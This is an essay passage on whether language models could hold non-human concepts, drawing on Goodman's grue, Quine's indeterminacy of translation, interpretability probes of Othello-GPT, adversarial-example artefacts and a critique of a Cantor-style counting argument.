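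Something similar happened with the word "mother." Until the 1980s, the woman who gave birth to a child was always the woman whose egg it came from. One person could have used "mother" to mean the woman who gave birth, and another to mean the woman who provided the egg, and they would have applied the word to exactly the same women. They would have discovered the difference only when clinics began to use donated eggs.

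The number of concepts that fit the record doubles with each untested case. If a concept sorts cases into yes and no, and 20 cases are untested, 2²⁰ concepts (more than a million) agree on everything so far. The rule from the potemkin study's framework, "5-7-5, unless the poem mentions the moon", is one such rival to the normal concept of a haiku.

Goodman answered that people trust "green" because they have long used it to make successful predictions. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that people evolved a sense of which things are alike because it helped their ancestors survive. Models did not evolve this sense, but they learn from text in which people write about green things and hardly ever about grue ones. This should steer them towards human concepts in the cases the text covers.

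Where it doesn't, a model has to extend the concept in its own way. Models from different companies might all extend it in the same way, because their designs and training are similar, but differently from how people would. This seems the most plausible way for a shared non-human concept to arise in systems that learned from human text. People could discover such a concept, since they and the models would judge new cases differently, and they might well be able to learn the rule the models follow.

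### When no behaviour would settle it

Quine raised a deeper problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because all three are present on the same occasions. The linguist can point to the ears and then the feet and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the answer only helps if the linguist has already translated the speakers' expression for "the same", which might instead mean "part of the same animal".

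Quine concluded that two complete ways of translating a language could both fit everything its speakers would ever say or do, and still contradict each other. This goes further than Goodman's puzzle, because looking at a new emerald in 2031 would distinguish "green" from "grue", while looking at more rabbits would never distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts.

Researchers can sometimes learn more by looking inside a model. Othello-GPT, for example, could record discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Given whose turn it is, the two records contain the same information, so researchers could not tell from the model's moves alone which one it uses. Simple probes can read "mine" and "yours" from inside the model, which is a good reason to prefer that description. Quine could object that preferring whatever a simple probe can read is itself a choice about how to translate, since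 he thought that beyond a certain point there is no further fact about what a speaker means.

If he was right, the problem applies to people as much as to models. Two English speakers could agree in everything they say about rabbits even if no fact made their concepts exactly the same. So it would be unfair to call a model's concept of rabbits alien just because nobody can rule out a strange translation of its words. A claim that models have non-human concepts should rest on observable differences in their answers or internal workings.

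### Real features or artefacts

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects Goodman's puzzle to patterns in photographs that networks use and people miss. Some researchers regarded these patterns as noise, while Ilyas and colleagues considered them real features of the data. Buckner suggests that some may be artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by how an instrument or a calculation interacts with the world.

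For example, a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch, although the horn itself doesn't change. Someone who doesn't know about this Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that the horn changed, but someone who does can use the drop in pitch to work out the train's speed. Weather radar measures the motion of rain in much the same way.

Another example comes from mathematics. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump in a signal overshoots the jump by about 9 percent of its height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot helps people find the jump, but it also makes the signal look higher than it is.

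Agreement between networks doesn't show whether a pattern is a real feature or an artefact. Cameras from different makers all produce lens flare, even though the flare isn't part of the scene. Language models could share artefacts too. Many of them split words into similar tokens, so they might all develop an internal state that tracks where the splits fall. That state could help them predict text and be absent in people, but it would reflect how the models receive text rather than an understanding of what the text is about. To tell a real feature from an artefact, researchers need an explanation of how the pattern arises, or a system that processes the same material in a very different way.

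People may also be better at recognizing such patterns than the word "alien" suggests. The psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images that fool networks and asked them to guess the network's label from a list, and their guesses were well above chance. The networks may have picked up a resemblance that people also notice, but not learned that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one.

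People may be able to understand a real pattern even if nobody can see it. Some animals with four types of colour receptor in their eyes can distinguish colours that look identical to most people. People can still measure the light and explain what the animal is responding to. Buckner is less optimistic about some scientific problems. He speculates that networks may predict the shapes of proteins from patterns that are spread over the whole molecule and too complex for people to grasp intuitively. Scientists could then predict and test without the feeling of understanding that usually comes with a good explanation. In the terms used here, such patterns would be unwieldy, and possibly unreachable.

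### Counting possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to think that some distinctions have no human description. They count any set of a model's internal states as a possible distinction, such as every state in which the model is representing Paris, or an arbitrary collection of states. A description is any finite string of symbols, including mathematics and computer code. If there are infinitely many states, there are more sets than descriptions.

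The proof goes back to Georg Cantor. Put all the descriptions of sets in a list, with shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Then choose an endless series of different states, *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on, and build a new set by this rule:

include *z*ₙ if the set with the *n*th description leaves it out, and leave *z*ₙ out if that set includes it

The new set differs from the first set on the list in whether it includes *z*₁, from the second in whether it includes *z*₂, and so on. Since the list contains every description, no description picks out the new set.

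The proof is valid, but it doesn't rely on any facts about language models. If a pebble can lie at any point on a beach, it has infinitely many possible positions, and some sets of those positions have no description. The same holds for a brain if the voltages of its cells can vary continuously. By this reasoning, people have just as many indescribable distinctions as models do, so the argument gives no reason to think the two differ.

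It also doesn't apply directly to real models, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A model therefore has a finite number of possible states, *N*, and 2ᴺ sets of them. Every set has a finite description, which is a list of its members. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and respond that most of the lists would be impossibly long. But that is also true of very simple things. Nine on–off switches have 512 possible states and about 10¹⁵⁴ sets of states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet there is no reason to think the switches have alien concepts.

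The description of a distinction that a model actually draws can't be nearly so long. Code counts as a description, so any distinction the model computes can be described by its program and weights, plus a note on which state to read and where to set the threshold. For a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, that comes to about 16 gigabytes, or the length of some 16,000 long novels. A real model therefore can't be using the sets in Cantor's proof that have no description at all. Its concepts could still be beyond human reach, since nobody could understand one by reading 16 gigabytes of weights, but at worst they would be like the explanation that the child at the chessboard couldn't follow.

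Pierucci and colleagues keep their claims within this limit. They say that whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts is an empirical question, and they expect a large overlap with human concepts because models learn mostly from human text. Their other theoretical point has the same limit. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, whether or not those functions make sense to people, but training determines which ones a network learns.

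An example from Pierucci and colleagues shows what the missing evidence would look like. A model's states for "love" and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem are both lists of numbers, so there is a state exactly halfway between them, although people have no idea what lies halfway between love and a theorem. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this midpoint, which exists by arithmetic alone, is of no interest in itself. It would become interesting if moving a model's state from "love" to the theorem changed its writing in a regular way across many prompts.
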